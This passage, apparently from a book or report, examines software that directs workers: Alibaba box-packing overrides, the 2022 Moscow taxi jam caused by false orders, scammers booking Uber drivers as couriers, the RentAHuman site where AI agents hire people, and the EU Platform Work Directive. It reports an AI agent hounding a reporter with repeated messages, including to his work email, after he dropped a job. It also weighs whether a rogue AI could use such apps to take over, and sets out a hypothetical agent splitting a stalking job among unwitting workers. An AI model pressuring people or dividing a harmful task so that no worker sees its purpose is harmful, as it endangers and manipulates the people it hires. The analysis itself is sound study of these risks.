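Amazon argued in its documents that nobody could properly measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. This is the reasoning behind Shobe's train, and it is partly right, but a company doesn't have to enforce every recommendation. It could block a random sample of managers' overrides and compare the results with those of the overrides it allowed. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues did something similar with a pricing algorithm, in an experiment covering 32,000 products in 12 countries. They blocked some of the prices that staff wanted to set in place of the algorithm's. To limit the risk to the business, they chose only from changes predicted to do worse than others, so the experiment can't measure the value of the best overrides. A warehouse would face the same difficulty, because a manager won't want to ignore the truck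 just to test the software.

### How Alibaba's packers depart from instructions

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, has measured overrides by workers rather than managers. Its packing program tells packers which size of box to use, which items to put in it, and in what order, so as to leave as little empty space as possible. According to *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, by Jiankun Sun, Dennis Zhang, Haoyuan Hu and Jan Van Mieghem, packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, typically by using a larger box.

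The researchers distinguish two causes of packers' deviations from the program's instructions. In an information deviation, the packer knows something that the program doesn't and has a better solution. She might see that a padded jacket will squash into half the space that the program has recorded for it. In a complexity deviation, the packer is unable or unwilling to follow the instruction exactly, perhaps because the items fit only in one awkward arrangement. Deviations increased packing time overall, even though some of them were improvements.

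The researchers responded by changing the program. They used machine learning to predict when a packer was likely to switch to a larger box, and the new program then adjusted its instructions for those packages in advance, often by recommending the larger box from the start. Why this can save money is easiest to see in a simplified version. Let $p$ be the chance that the packer gives up on the small box, $a$ the cost of the time she wastes trying it, and $k$ the extra cost of the larger box. Recommending the small box has an expected extra cost of $p(a+k)$, while recommending the larger one always costs $k$. The program should therefore recommend the larger box when

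$$p(a+k)>k,\qquad\text{that is, when } p>\frac{k}{a+k}.$$

If a failed attempt costs 6 cents of labor and the larger box costs 2 cents more, the program should recommend the larger box whenever the chance that the packer will switch to it is above 25 percent. If the chance is 5 percent, the program should recommend the small box, even though an occasional attempt will fail.

Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested the real program from August 27 to September 9, 2018, with 757 workers and 782,360 packages. They randomly assigned orders to the old program or the new one. Among packages the new program had flagged as likely to cause trouble, the share that workers switched to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 percent. The business school where Zhang worked reported in Olin Blog (2021) that the new program could save Alibaba more than $2.6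 million a year, because the time saved would be worth more than any extra spending on boxes.

The program gave the packers instructions closer to what they would have done anyway, much as DoorDash's software is designed to send each offer to a courier who is likely to accept it. The packers did not become more obedient, and they still switched boxes for nearly a quarter of the packages in this group.

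The 5.8 percent also doesn't show that people obey software 94 percent of the time. Most of the recommended boxes were presumably fine, and a packer has no strong reason to object to a box. To measure obedience, researchers would need to count how often packers follow instructions they believe are wrong.

### Taking tasks from a program or a person

In an experiment at another Alibaba operation, workers worked faster when their orders came from software. Bai, Dai and colleagues published it in 2022 as *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*. The result is evidence against the concern that workers who can't refuse software's orders might resent them and slow down.

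The experiment lasted 15 days in 2019 and involved 50 workers who collected items from shelves. Half got their lists of items from a machine, which they understood to be using an algorithm, and half got theirs from a person who was secretly following the same algorithm. Because both groups' lists came from the same algorithm, any difference between the groups should come from who appeared to be choosing the tasks or from how workers received them. The researchers collected data on 4,486 lists and 108 daily questionnaires.

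The workers thought the machine assigned tasks more fairly, and those who received tasks from it worked faster. Olin Blog, writing before the study was published, put the increase at 17 to 19 percent, while Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* put it at 15.56 to 17.86 percent. The gain was larger for workers with more education and for those who cared more about how difficult their lists were. A picker who suspects her supervisor of giving the easy lists to his friends may prefer to get hers from a machine. Delve attributes the gain to the workers' belief that the process was fair, whether or not it was.

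The result weakens the assumption that people will cooperate less when they know their orders come from software, though the sample was only fifty workers doing simple tasks in one warehouse. It may also help explain why Amazon's managers reacted so differently. The Alibaba pickers received tasks either way, and the software only replaced a person who might have had favorites. Amazon's staffing software took a decision away from the managers, while the company still judged them on the results.

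### The right to override and the habit of using it

People have a right to override a program when they have both permission to set aside its decisions and a practical way to do so. How often they use that right is a separate matter. At BFI4 in 2019, managers had the right, but their bosses discouraged them from using it regularly. In the 2026 pilot, some managers were so used to overriding the system that they hid hours when it got in their way.

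Laws that require human oversight can give a manager the right to override the software, but she also needs time to use it. A program that recalculates every three minutes can produce 20 sets of recommendations an hour. If she spends 30 seconds checking each set, that takes ten minutes of every hour, on top of enforcing pace targets and her other work on the floor. She will probably start approving most of the recommendations without looking at them.

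A manager who overrules the program also needs information that it lacks. Bloomberg Businessweek cites federal figures showing that warehouse supervisors each had about ten frontline workers in 2012 and almost twice as many in 2020. Maju Kuruvilla, a former Amazon engineering executive, told the magazine that bosses had sometimes become little more than "faces behind laptops". Amazon's executives hoped that more automation would free managers to spend time with their workers. A manager who did so might override the program less often but with better reason, because she would know her workers.

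Overriding everything is also a poor safeguard. Engineers who receive hundreds of complaints about ordinary staffing changes may struggle to spot the one about a dangerous mistake. A company could let managers overrule the software but discourage them from doing it routinely by asking for a short reason each time, then checking which reasons usually turn out to be correct.

The reported overrides at Amazon and Alibaba were all about how to do the work, such as how many people to use or which box to choose. Managers intervened when packages circled the building or workers stood idle, but they would have no such warning of a harmful order that moved smoothly.

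Hard enforcement would take the decision away from people on the warehouse floor, although Amazon's engineers could still change the program or switch it off. An engineer in another city would have to hear about the late truck from someone at the warehouse and act before the next recalculation three minutes later.

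## False orders: the Moscow taxi jam of 2022 and drivers sent by fraudsters

Drivers, couriers and managers have resisted dispatch software over pay, deadlines and staffing. A false order gives a worker none of these reasons to object, because it looks and pays like an ordinary job. In Moscow in 2022, attackers used false orders to fill a road with taxis. In the United States, fraudsters book ride-hailing drivers to collect cash from scam victims.

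### The Moscow taxi jam

On the morning of September 1, 2022, six months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, somebody sent a group of Yandex Taxi drivers to Kutuzovsky Prospekt, a major road into central Moscow. Yandex Taxi is the ride-hailing service of the Russian internet company Yandex. So many drivers arrived at once that they caused a traffic jam and got stuck in it.

Yandex said that "several dozen drivers" had received bulk orders to the Fili district, according to Engadget's *Anonymous claims responsibility for Moscow traffic jam tied to app exploit*. It also said that the fake orders had kept drivers in traffic for about 40 minutes, as TaxiPoint reported, and that the jam had lasted less than an hour, according to VOI's *Moscow Traffic Concluding Hackers Call Online Taxis At The Same Time*. Other accounts described a much bigger attack. One tweet claimed that a hacker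 had ordered every available taxi to the road, and Security Affairs reported that the street was completely blocked for more than two hours.

Yandex had reason to play down the attack, and the attackers' supporters had reason to exaggerate it. Sixty cars in single file, at seven meters each, form a line 420 meters long. That could slow a busy road, but it probably wouldn't close a wide avenue for two hours.

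Nobody claimed responsibility at first. Several Twitter accounts then took credit in the name of Anonymous, a loose hacking collective, and said they had worked with the IT Army of Ukraine, a group of volunteer hackers. The claim fits the circumstances, but anyone can tweet as Anonymous, and Yandex did not confirm who was behind the attack.

The method is also unclear. Newsweek wrote that hackers broke into the app and that Yandex said it had fixed the vulnerability they used. TaxiPoint instead described someone making many bookings through the platform, which might take little more than some accounts and not the technical skill needed to break in.

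Either way, each driver presumably saw one ordinary trip on his phone. He couldn't see that dozens of others were going to the same place, although Yandex's computers had that information. The human dispatcher in the first section would probably have asked why a caller wanted forty cabs at one address. Yandex's program evidently had no check that stopped the orders in time, and the company later said it had strengthened its algorithm for detecting such attacks. A simple limit on cars per address wouldn't work well, because a stadium or a railway station can need dozens of taxis on a normal evening. The program has to detect whether demand is unusual for that place and hour.

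The traffic jam made the attack obvious immediately. People had used a taxi app to do roughly what the commenter on Timothy B. Lee's essay imagined a rogue AI doing with a map service, and the drivers followed the false orders. But the jam cleared the same day, and Yandex changed its software, so the incident doesn't show how an AI would get from causing traffic jams to taking over.

### How fraudsters use drivers as couriers

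In a grandparent scam, a caller poses as an elderly person's grandchild, who is supposedly in jail after a car accident. A second caller poses as the grandchild's lawyer and demands money for bail or legal fees. The callers insist on secrecy, sometimes citing an invented court order. In November 2023, the FBI warned that fraudsters were using "witting or unwitting couriers, such as ride share drivers" to collect the money.

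By using an unwitting driver, the fraudster avoids sending an accomplice, who would want a larger share and could identify him to the police. The driver needs no persuading to accept a normal fare for what looks like an ordinary errand, whereas the victim has to believe a frightening story and keep it from her family. Lee's doubts about an AI's ability to win people's trust therefore apply to the victim but hardly to the driver.

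The practice goes back to at least 2021. That April, the sheriff of Volusia County, Florida, released a video of an Uber driver delivering $17,500 of a 78-year-old woman's money to the man who had hired him. The driver cooperated with detectives and faced no charges, according to WINK News (2021). TribLive described another Florida case in which fraudsters told a victim to expect a silver Toyota with an Uber plate on the dashboard. Ride-hailing apps show the customer which car is coming, and passing that description to the victim probably made the courier look more official.

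Fraudsters have also booked rides for their victims. Krebs on Security's *Scammers Sent Uber to Take Elderly Lady to the Bank* (2022) describes a case in which they sent a car to take a woman to her bank. Such a trip would look like any other errand to the driver.

### The killing of Lo-Letha Hall

On the morning of March 25, 2024, callers told William Brock, an 81-year-old man near South Charleston, Ohio, that a relative of his was in jail, and threatened to kill him and his family unless he paid $12,000. Police believe that one of the callers or an accomplice then used Uber's app to order a package pickup at his house (Scolforo, 2024, *Uber and authorities are probing hoax calls*).

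Lo-Letha Hall, who was 61 and had driven for Uber for more than a decade, accepted the job. Law&Crime's *Man tricked by scammers into fatally shooting defenseless Uber driver 6 times* reports that the callers had told Brock to give the money to a woman matching her description. When she came to the door and asked for the package, he took her for one of the people threatening him. He pointed a revolver at her, demanded to know who the callers were, took her phone and refused to let her leave. Her estate later said in a lawsuit that she had tried to explain she worked for Uber, according to Dayton Daily News' *Estate of Columbus Uber driver shot in Clark County files wrongful death* (2025).

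Brock shot her six times and called 911 only afterward. She died in surgery later that day. One of the scammers phoned him again while the police were at the house, and officers recorded the call.

Brock argued at trial that he acted in self-defense. On January 14, 2026, the jury convicted him of murder, felonious assault and kidnapping. His lawyer then asked for an acquittal or a new trial over the jury's instructions on the castle doctrine, under which a person can be presumed to have acted in self-defense against someone unlawfully in their home. The lawyer argued that the home included the attached porch that Hall had entered. The judge conceded that the instruction was incomplete but ruled that the doctrine didn't cover the facts, so the mistake had not harmed Brock, according to WHIO-TV's *Judge makes ruling on request for new trial in murder case* (2026). On February 2, the judge sentenced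 Brock to 21 years to life, according to Court TV's *Man sentenced for killing Uber driver sent to his home by scammers* (2026).

Only the scammers knew how the phone calls and the order were connected. Hall knew that a customer wanted her to collect a package from an address, but she knew nothing about the calls. Brock knew about the calls but didn't know that the woman at his door was a stranger doing a job from an app. Uber had a record of the account that placed the order, but not of the reason for it.

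Hall had good reason to trust the app, which had sent her to real customers for years. But a driver who trusts the app also trusts anyone who can place an order through it, and she has no separate way to judge that person.

### How often this happens

Local warnings suggest that the practice is fairly common. The Cape Coral Police Department in Florida reported several cases with unwitting Uber and Lyft drivers in a single week. The available national figures measure related crimes rather than this one:

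| Period | What the FBI counted | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2023 | Grandparent scams, whatever the method of payment | More than 195 | At least $1.9 million |
| May to December 2023 | Scams in which couriers collected cash or precious metals | Not given | More than $55 million |
| 2025 | Gold courier scams | About 725 | $311.8 million |

The 2025 figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), and the $55 million figure comes from an FBI warning published in January 2024. The categories differ, so the table doesn't show how fast any one crime has grown.

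It also can't show how many couriers were innocent drivers. The 2025 losses average about $430,000 per complaint, compared with less than $10,000 for the grandparent scams. A fraudster expecting $430,000 in gold has good reason to send someone he knows instead of a stranger from an app, so unwitting drivers may be more common in the smaller thefts. The FBI's Boston office warned only that drivers "are not always aware they are facilitating a crime", according to the Charlestown Patriot-Bridge's *FBI Boston Warns of Increase in Gold Bar and Bulk Cash Courier* (2025).

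All these figures leave out victims who never complained. Some older victims keep quiet because they fear their relatives will stop trusting them with money.

### What Uber checks

Uber introduced its package service, Uber Connect, in April 2020. At launch, it required packages to weigh less than 30 pounds, be worth less than $100 and be securely sealed. Brock's $12,000 would have been 120 times the value limit. The seal protects the customer's privacy and spares the driver arguments about missing items, but it also prevents the driver from checking the contents, which makes the other rules hard to enforce. In Cape Coral, fraudsters told victims to disguise the cash so that drivers wouldn't recognize it.

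Six drivers in the United States and Australia told NBC News that they thought they might have carried packages containing illegal drugs, according to Entrepreneur's *Uber Courier Drivers Are Concerned Their Cars Are Being Used to Move*. One said he had tried to contact Uber about it, mostly without success.

Uber's other checks concern the customer's identity. In December 2020, two customers killed Cherno Ceesay, an Uber driver in Washington state. In their *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2021), Amie Drammeh and two other relatives of Ceesay alleged that the killers had opened their account moments earlier with invented personal details and an unverified form of payment. The family and Uber settled the case in 2025, according to Mealey's *Parties Settle In Suit Alleging Uber Breached Duty Of Care* (2025). Uber has since required people who open an account with a prepaid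 card, gift card or Venmo to upload an identity document.

In September 2024, about six months after Hall's death, Uber began checking American riders' details against outside databases and showing drivers a badge for riders it had verified. By November, nearly two-thirds of active US riders had a badge, according to Uber and CLEAR (2024). The companies' partnership lets riders verify themselves through CLEAR, an identity company. But riders without a badge could still request trips (Bloomberg Law, *Uber to Verify Riders’ Identities as Part of Driver Safety Push*, 2024).

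Uber introduced the badge to make drivers feel safer with their passengers, and did not present it as a response to parcel fraud. It may still deter some fraudsters, because a verified name gives the police a lead. But it can't show why a customer wants a package collected, and a fraudster might use somebody else's account. DoorDash's staff at least interview a business before its software can request couriers, but they don't vet each order this way.

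After Hall's death, Uber banned the account that had placed the order and helped investigators.

### How the frauds came to light

On May 26, 2026, Michael Thomas, a retired police officer, accepted an Uber fare of about $20 near Sedona, Arizona. A woman in her nineties came toward his car with a walker and a bag. He asked whether she was Sam, the name on the request. She said no and asked whether he was a courier. Thomas asked whether someone was telling her to hand over gift cards, and she said she couldn't talk about it because it was confidential. He told her it was a scam.

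Accounts differ on why he was there. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Sedona elder fraud thwarted by retired cop turned Uber driver* reports that he pulled into her driveway by mistake while looking for another passenger. Giddens (2026), in *Retired police officer stops courier scam attempt on nonagenarian*, describes her as the passenger he was picking up. In either case, the app gave him no information about the fraud. He found out by talking to her, and his police experience helped him recognize the signs of fraud in her answers.

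Families have also stopped these thefts. In Parma, Ohio, relatives alerted the police, who met the Uber drivers when they arrived, got their help and followed them to the drop-off point, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Consumer Warning*. Using drivers kept the fraudsters away from the victim's door, but someone still had to collect the money at the drop-off point, where officers arrested suspects who belonged to a network operating in three states.

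Drivers can help the police in this way partly because each trip leaves records, including an account, a payment, two addresses and a route. In the Florida case with the silver Toyota, Uber confirmed the trip, and the police sought more of the company's data with a search warrant. But nearly two years after Hall's death, investigators had a banned account and a recorded phone call and still had not identified the scammers.

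We can't estimate from the known cases how often drivers go along with a fraud. A driver who feels uneasy and declines may leave only an ordinary refusal on record, and unreported thefts aren't counted. The tasks were also ordinary ones, such as driving to an address or carrying a sealed package. The cases show that drivers will unknowingly do their usual work for a criminal, but they are much weaker evidence of whether drivers would do something that looked dangerous or wrong.

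People planned these frauds, made the threatening calls and waited for the cash. An AI agent with a working account could have placed the same orders, but it would still have needed someone at the drop-off point to collect $12,000 in cash.

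## RentAHuman: a marketplace where AI agents can hire people

On RentAHuman, an AI agent can hire a person directly, without going through a ride-hailing or delivery app. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched the site in February 2026 with the pitch "robots need your body", Wilkins reported that week in *New Site Lets AI Rent Human Bodies*. Within three weeks, the site claimed more than half a million registered workers. But people, rather than AI agents, seem to have posted most of the tasks, and few workers seem to have earned anything.

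### How an agent hires a person

Workers create a profile with their location, skills and hourly rate. According to Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks*, at launch they also had to give a cryptocurrency wallet address because the site usually paid in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. The site has since added card and bank payments.

People can hire workers through the website. An AI agent can connect through an API, as a shop's software does with DoorDash, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI models use outside tools. A connected agent can search for workers, send instructions and release payment, according to Financial Express' *Beyond the bot*.

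Suppose an agent needs to find out whether a shop has closed down. It could message someone who lives nearby, or post a task, which the site calls a bounty, offering $12 for a photograph of the shop's front door before noon. People apply, and the agent picks one. The site holds the $12 in escrow. The worker uploads her photograph, the agent compares it with the request, and the site releases the money to her once the agent approves.

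These are the same six steps as in the kettle example from the first section, but they work differently:

| Step | Dispatch platform | RentAHuman |
|---|---|---|
| Task entry | Mostly fixed fields, such as two addresses | Free text |
| Choice of worker | A program offers or assigns the task | People apply and the requester picks one, or the requester contacts someone |
| Instruction | The company's app | The requester's own words |
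| Check of completion | Scans, photographs and the phone's location | Whatever evidence the requester asks for |
| Payment | The company pays by its own formula | The requester approves the work and the site releases the money |
| Penalty | Fewer offers, or deactivation | The requester withholds the payment |

Requesters can describe tasks in free text, so they can ask for things that no ride-hailing app offers. But RentAHuman can't supply a worker as reliably as Uber, which already has drivers waiting in their cars. Somebody has to find the listing and apply, and then the requester has to respond. In launch week, Wilkins found a $40 task to collect a package from a San Francisco post office. It had attracted 30 applications, but after two days nobody had collected the package.

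The requester also can't track a worker's phone as Uber does, so many listings ask for other evidence. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks collected on May 31, all but one of them from RentAHuman. About 37 percent asked for a photograph, 27 percent for a video and 31 percent for proof of the worker's identity. Nearly half involved doing something in the physical world. A worker might therefore have to prove her identity to earn a few dollars, without knowing whether the requester is a person.

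### What requesters asked for

In the first systematic study of the site, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, independent researchers Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) analysed the 303 tasks publicly visible on February 20. A single task could be open to hundreds of workers, so the 303 tasks offered 12,049 places in total. The median pay was $25 per worker.

Each task has an identifier that shows how the poster connected to the site. Of the 303 tasks, 204 came through the website, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. The researchers call the API and MCP programmatic channels, which together account for 99 tasks, or 32.7 percent.

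Two coders then read every task separately and judged whether it raised a security concern. They disagreed about 24 tasks and discussed those, treating a task as harmless if they still couldn't agree. They sorted the worrying ones into six classes:

- Reconnaissance and verification (12 tasks): collecting information about a place, an organization or a person.
- Account fraud (8): opening accounts in bulk for somebody else.
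- Social media manipulation (5): paying people to follow or comment.
- Referral fraud (5): signing up for financial services so that the poster collects a bonus.
- Identity proxy (4): posing as another person, for example in job interviews.
- Getting around login security (1): help with one-time codes.

The largest class is mixed. It includes an alarming task to find a named individual in San Francisco and approach them in person, but also seven tasks from a system that had workers phone a public library and similar places to check basic facts.

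Mehta and Deshkumar also tested seven simple rules that the site could use to screen tasks. Some flagged wording about creating accounts, sharing passwords or keeping the work secret. Others flagged requests to move the conversation to another app, or very low pay combined with many openings. Together the rules flagged 52 tasks, of which the researchers judged 51 to be real abuse and one a false alarm.

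That probably overstates how well the rules work. The six classes total only 35 tasks, so at least 16 of the 51 are unaccounted for. The researchers also wrote the rules after reading the same 303 tasks, and they did not count obvious tests and spam as false alarms. The rules would probably do worse on new listings, especially once posters learned to change their wording, as the researchers acknowledge. Still, some posters openly requested fraud and their tasks stayed up, so even crude screening would have been an improvement in February.

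Screening is harder on RentAHuman than on a taxi app, which can look for unusual demand at one address. People already pay strangers on the site for tasks such as counting pigeons, so an unusual request is difficult to define.

### Whether an AI chose the task

The 99 programmatic tasks came through channels built for software, which doesn't mean that an AI decided on them. Here are three ways in which the task of photographing the shop could have reached the site:

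- A shopkeeper writes the task himself, and an ordinary script uploads it through the API.
- He tells an AI agent to hire someone to photograph a rival's shop, and the agent writes the listing and posts it.
- He asks an agent to study the local market, and the agent decides that it needs a photograph and hires someone to take it.

Only the agent studying the market chose the task. All three listings would count toward the 99, and the two that an agent wrote could look identical.

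Mehta and Deshkumar found other good evidence of automation. One MCP account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds between them, which is very fast for someone typing. Several accounts reused nearly the same titles. The library system told workers to send their answers to web addresses where software would collect them. One was the address every computer uses for itself, so a worker who used it would have reached only her own machine. Presumably nobody had checked the listing before it was posted. But all this evidence concerns who posted the tasks, and a person could have chosen them beforehand.

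A few tasks read as if an AI had thought of them. An account called Clawdia asked for someone to bring a cold soft drink to a man outside a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Another account offered $90 for a robot shell design and explained, "I need a body." An AI may have thought of either task, or its owner may have written it as a joke.

The count can also miss AI activity, because an agent that operates a web browser looks like a human visitor. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore call 32.7 percent a lower bound. That is reasonable for the share of tasks that software posted, but the number of tasks that an AI chose could be well below 99 or above it.

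YeckehZaare's later study used the site's labels for requesters instead. Of the 779 tasks, 676 were labeled "human", 72 had a label linking them to an agent or bot, and 31 were labeled "other". According to Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, YeckehZaare told El País that users or the platform set these labels and that nothing in the public data can verify them. Liteplo told the newspaper that most listings come from humans who run or use agents, and that users identify themselves.

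The figures of 33 percent in February and 9 percent in May come from studies that measured different things, so they don't show that the agents' share fell. In February, the site labeled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that had used the API or MCP. Neither study shows how many tasks an AI chose.

Three quarters of the 72 tasks with agent labels involved physical action, compared with 45 percent of those with human labels. This would fit with agents hiring people for things they can't do themselves, but the 72 tasks came from only 20 displayed names, and 30 of the tasks were research fieldwork. YeckehZaare treats the difference as something to test in a new study.

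### Hundreds of thousands of profiles, few paid tasks

Two days after the launch, the site claimed more than 73,000 workers, but Wilkins could see only 83 profiles. On February 11 it claimed about 392,000. Only a fraction of them had connected the wallet they needed to receive money, according to Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026). RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, now claims more than 787,000.

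At one point in February, RentAHuman displayed more than 160,000 workers but 81 agents posting jobs, or about 2,000 workers for each agent, according to Financial Express.

Neither study could see payments, but Mehta and Deshkumar found few hires. By their highest count, requesters had filled 295 of the 12,049 places. Only 37 tasks had the status "completed", and 35 of those showed no worker hired. The researchers suspect that some requesters take the work and never pay. One of the researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. A single trial can't show how common this is, and some requesters may have marked an inactive listing as completed to close it. In YeckehZaare's sample from May, more than half of the tasks had already been cancelled.

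Reporters who tried to find work had little success. Reece Rogers of WIRED offered to work for $20 an hour and then for $5, but nobody contacted him. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, he had made no money after two days. In TV BUS's *Intenté convertirme en empleado de una IA*, another reporter describes getting 29 profile views and having no applications accepted. Some listings from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, were tests that told people not to apply.

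Workers had similar complaints months later. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) describes four registered workers who had never been hired by an AI, and one account with three dollars in it. In Futurism's *Liberation Day*, a man who took a job releasing a lobster said he never received the $270 that a bot told him had left escrow.

Liteplo claims on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page that the site reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of launch. That is four cents per user each month, and it may not have come from tasks at all. The site was charging workers $10 a month for a verified profile, so 2,000 subscribers would account for all of it.

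### Tasks with no reason given

One agent did quickly accept Rogers for a $110 job delivering flowers to Anthropic, Wilkins recounts in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*. When Rogers learned the job was a marketing stunt for an AI startup, he stopped replying. The agent sent him ten messages within a day, at times every half hour, and then wrote to his work email address. The messages didn't work, because he didn't depend on the site for income and had nothing to lose by ignoring them.

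Somebody in Porto was more willing, and did a €9 task that involved walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video, without blocking the entrances. The listing didn't include a reason. A courier with a sealed parcel can assume that somebody wants it, but the person in Porto could see that this task had no obvious purpose.

This is evidence that some people will follow an unexplained instruction from a stranger for a small payment, but it involves only one person doing something harmless in a public square. Nobody knows how many others read the listing and ignored it, or whether an AI posted it. The site also attracts people who are curious about odd jobs, so its users may be more willing than most people to accept such a task.

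In Budapest, a worker earned $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". Hungarian artist Peter Weiler requested the task.

### Who answers for harm

An AI agent has no legal identity, so a worker can't sue it and a prosecutor can't charge it. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, asks who the other party to the worker's contract is. It could be the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, or RentAHuman itself. Escrow makes the question less urgent when the dispute is only about pay, because the site already holds the money. RentAHuman was also handling disputes manually, according to Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*.

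Crime raises harder questions. The commentary describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to find out everything about somebody's daily routine. The agent splits the job into small observations and gives each to a different worker, so none of them can see that they are helping to stalk someone. The scammers who sent Lo-Letha Hall to William Brock's house also relied on each person knowing only part of the plan. But in the commentary's example, at least a human gave an order with an obviously bad purpose, and the main difficulty would be finding that person.

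Now suppose nobody intended harm. A landlord asks an agent to check whether one of his houses is empty, and the agent hires a worker to climb the back fence and look through the windows. The agent has the wrong address, and the worker frightens a family. The landlord never wrote or saw the instruction. Criminal liability generally depends on what a defendant intended, knew or recklessly ignored, and civil liability depends on what he should have foreseen. The commentary argues that an agent can produce an unlawful instruction that its user could not have predicted, which leaves a gap between what the user authorized and what happened.

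The gap may be narrower than that suggests. The landlord couldn't have predicted the fence, but he could have predicted that an unsupervised agent hiring strangers would sometimes give them bad instructions. A court might well find him careless for not checking. The worker knew she was climbing a fence, so she may share the blame. A worker who had only photographed the house from the street would have a much better defence. RentAHuman could point to terms of service that disclaim responsibility, but whether that protected it would depend on the country and what the company knew.

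If the worker falls off the fence, she may have to pay her own medical bills. Financial Express found no mention of insurance or worker protection on the site in its early days.

The site can screen users. When the lawyer tried to register from Iran, he got a message that its tasks were not available in his country. Mehta and Deshkumar propose safeguards for the tasks as well. The site would tell workers whether a listing came through the website, the API or MCP, and a person would have to approve risky listings. Under the approval rule, somebody would have had to read the instruction about the fence before a worker saw it, and a court would know whom to question about it.

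## Laws that limit automated control of workers

Under a directive that the European Union adopted in October 2024, only a human may close a platform worker's account. Software may still decide which jobs the worker gets, when, and at what price, provided that the company explains these decisions and monitors their effects.

The Platform Work Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, gave the European Union's 27 member states until December 2, 2026, to write its minimum rules into their own laws.

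### What the directive requires

The directive covers "digital labour platforms". These are services that customers request at least partly online, that depend on organizing individuals' paid work, and that use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Uber and the food delivery apps clearly fit this definition. An Amazon warehouse probably doesn't, because Amazon sells goods there rather than matching customers' requests with available workers.

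Platforms have five main duties toward the people who work through them.

- Disclosure. By a worker's first day, the platform must tell her in writing what its systems monitor and which decisions they make or support. It has to list the main factors in those decisions, their relative importance, and how her own behaviour affects the outcome.
- Oversight. The platform must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers at least every two years, together with workers' representatives. The staff who do this need the training and authority to override the software, and the platform may not punish them for using it.
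- Explanation and review. A worker can ask for an explanation of an automated decision and discuss it with a contact person. If she requests a review, the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or compensate her, and take steps to prevent a repeat, which can mean changing the system or switching it off.
- Human decision. A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm.
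- Safety. The platform must assess the risks that its systems pose, including accidents and mental strain, and take preventive measures. It may not use them in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers.

A company that violates the data protection requirements in the first four duties can be fined up to the maximum under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. That maximum is €20 million or 4 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

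### Assigning a job and closing an account

Some of these duties apply when the software chooses a worker, while others apply only to what happens to her later:

| Duty | Assignment of tasks | Consequences for the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Main factors and their relative importance | Grounds for closing an account or refusing payment |
| Oversight | Evaluation at least every two years | Evaluation at least every two years |
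| Explanation and review | Explanation on request, after the event | Written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and a review on request |
| Human decision | Not required | Required for suspending, restricting or closing an account |
| Safety | Covers risks from assignments and deadlines, for employees only | Covers risks from monitoring and ratings, for employees only |

Estonia's new law requires platforms to tell workers whether declining orders reduces their future offers, according to ERR News' *Platform Work Act passes, boosting rights for Bolt, Wolt drivers and couriers*. The British drivers who met with Binns and colleagues were troubled by not knowing whether refusing a trip would mean losing later ones, and similar disclosure could tell them.

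Review is much less useful for a single assignment. A courier who thinks the program wrongly gave a delivery to someone else can ask why, but the delivery will be finished long before the two weeks are up. The answer could still help the courier if it reveals a rule that will affect her again.

One practical reason to leave assignment to software is the number of orders. Spending ten seconds checking each of Meituan's 60 million daily orders would take about 167,000 hours of work a day. Companies close workers' accounts much less often. Uber says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low customer ratings in 2021. One employee could have spent a full working day on each case and finished in about six months.

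The safety duty comes closest to limiting the assignments themselves. A delivery deadline that riders can meet only by running red lights would seem to count as undue pressure, although the directive, like the Chinese instruction about the "strictest algorithm", sets no numerical limit. The duty protects only people whom the law treats as employees, but the directive makes that status easier to win. When the facts show direction and control, a court must presume employment unless the platform proves otherwise. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) advises companies that a self-employment contract will carry little weight if the app in effect manages the worker.

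Courts may still find that some drivers are self-employed. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to classify all Uber drivers as employees, according to Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions. The right to a review also excludes "business users", a term from an earlier EU regulation on online platforms. This exclusion could apply to some self-employed drivers who sell rides to the public.

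Companies have tried to soften these duties. While Estonia was drafting its law, the delivery company Wolt objected to "continuous" human oversight and asked for periodic checks instead. It also wanted an exception for trade secrets, and a duty to change or stop a faulty system only when that was proportionate to the harm, according to ERR News' *Wolt wants parts of new platform work legislation dropped*. Estonia eventually adopted only the directive's minimum requirements, after lobbying by Wolt and the ride-hailing company Bolt.

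### After the deadline

Most governments missed the deadline for transposing the directive. By late November 2026, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, according to Human Rights Watch. About half of the other 24 countries were debating legislation, and eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Germany's labour ministry then confirmed that the country had missed the deadline and that ministries were still discussing the bill (summarized in Head Topics, *Deutschland verpasst Frist*).

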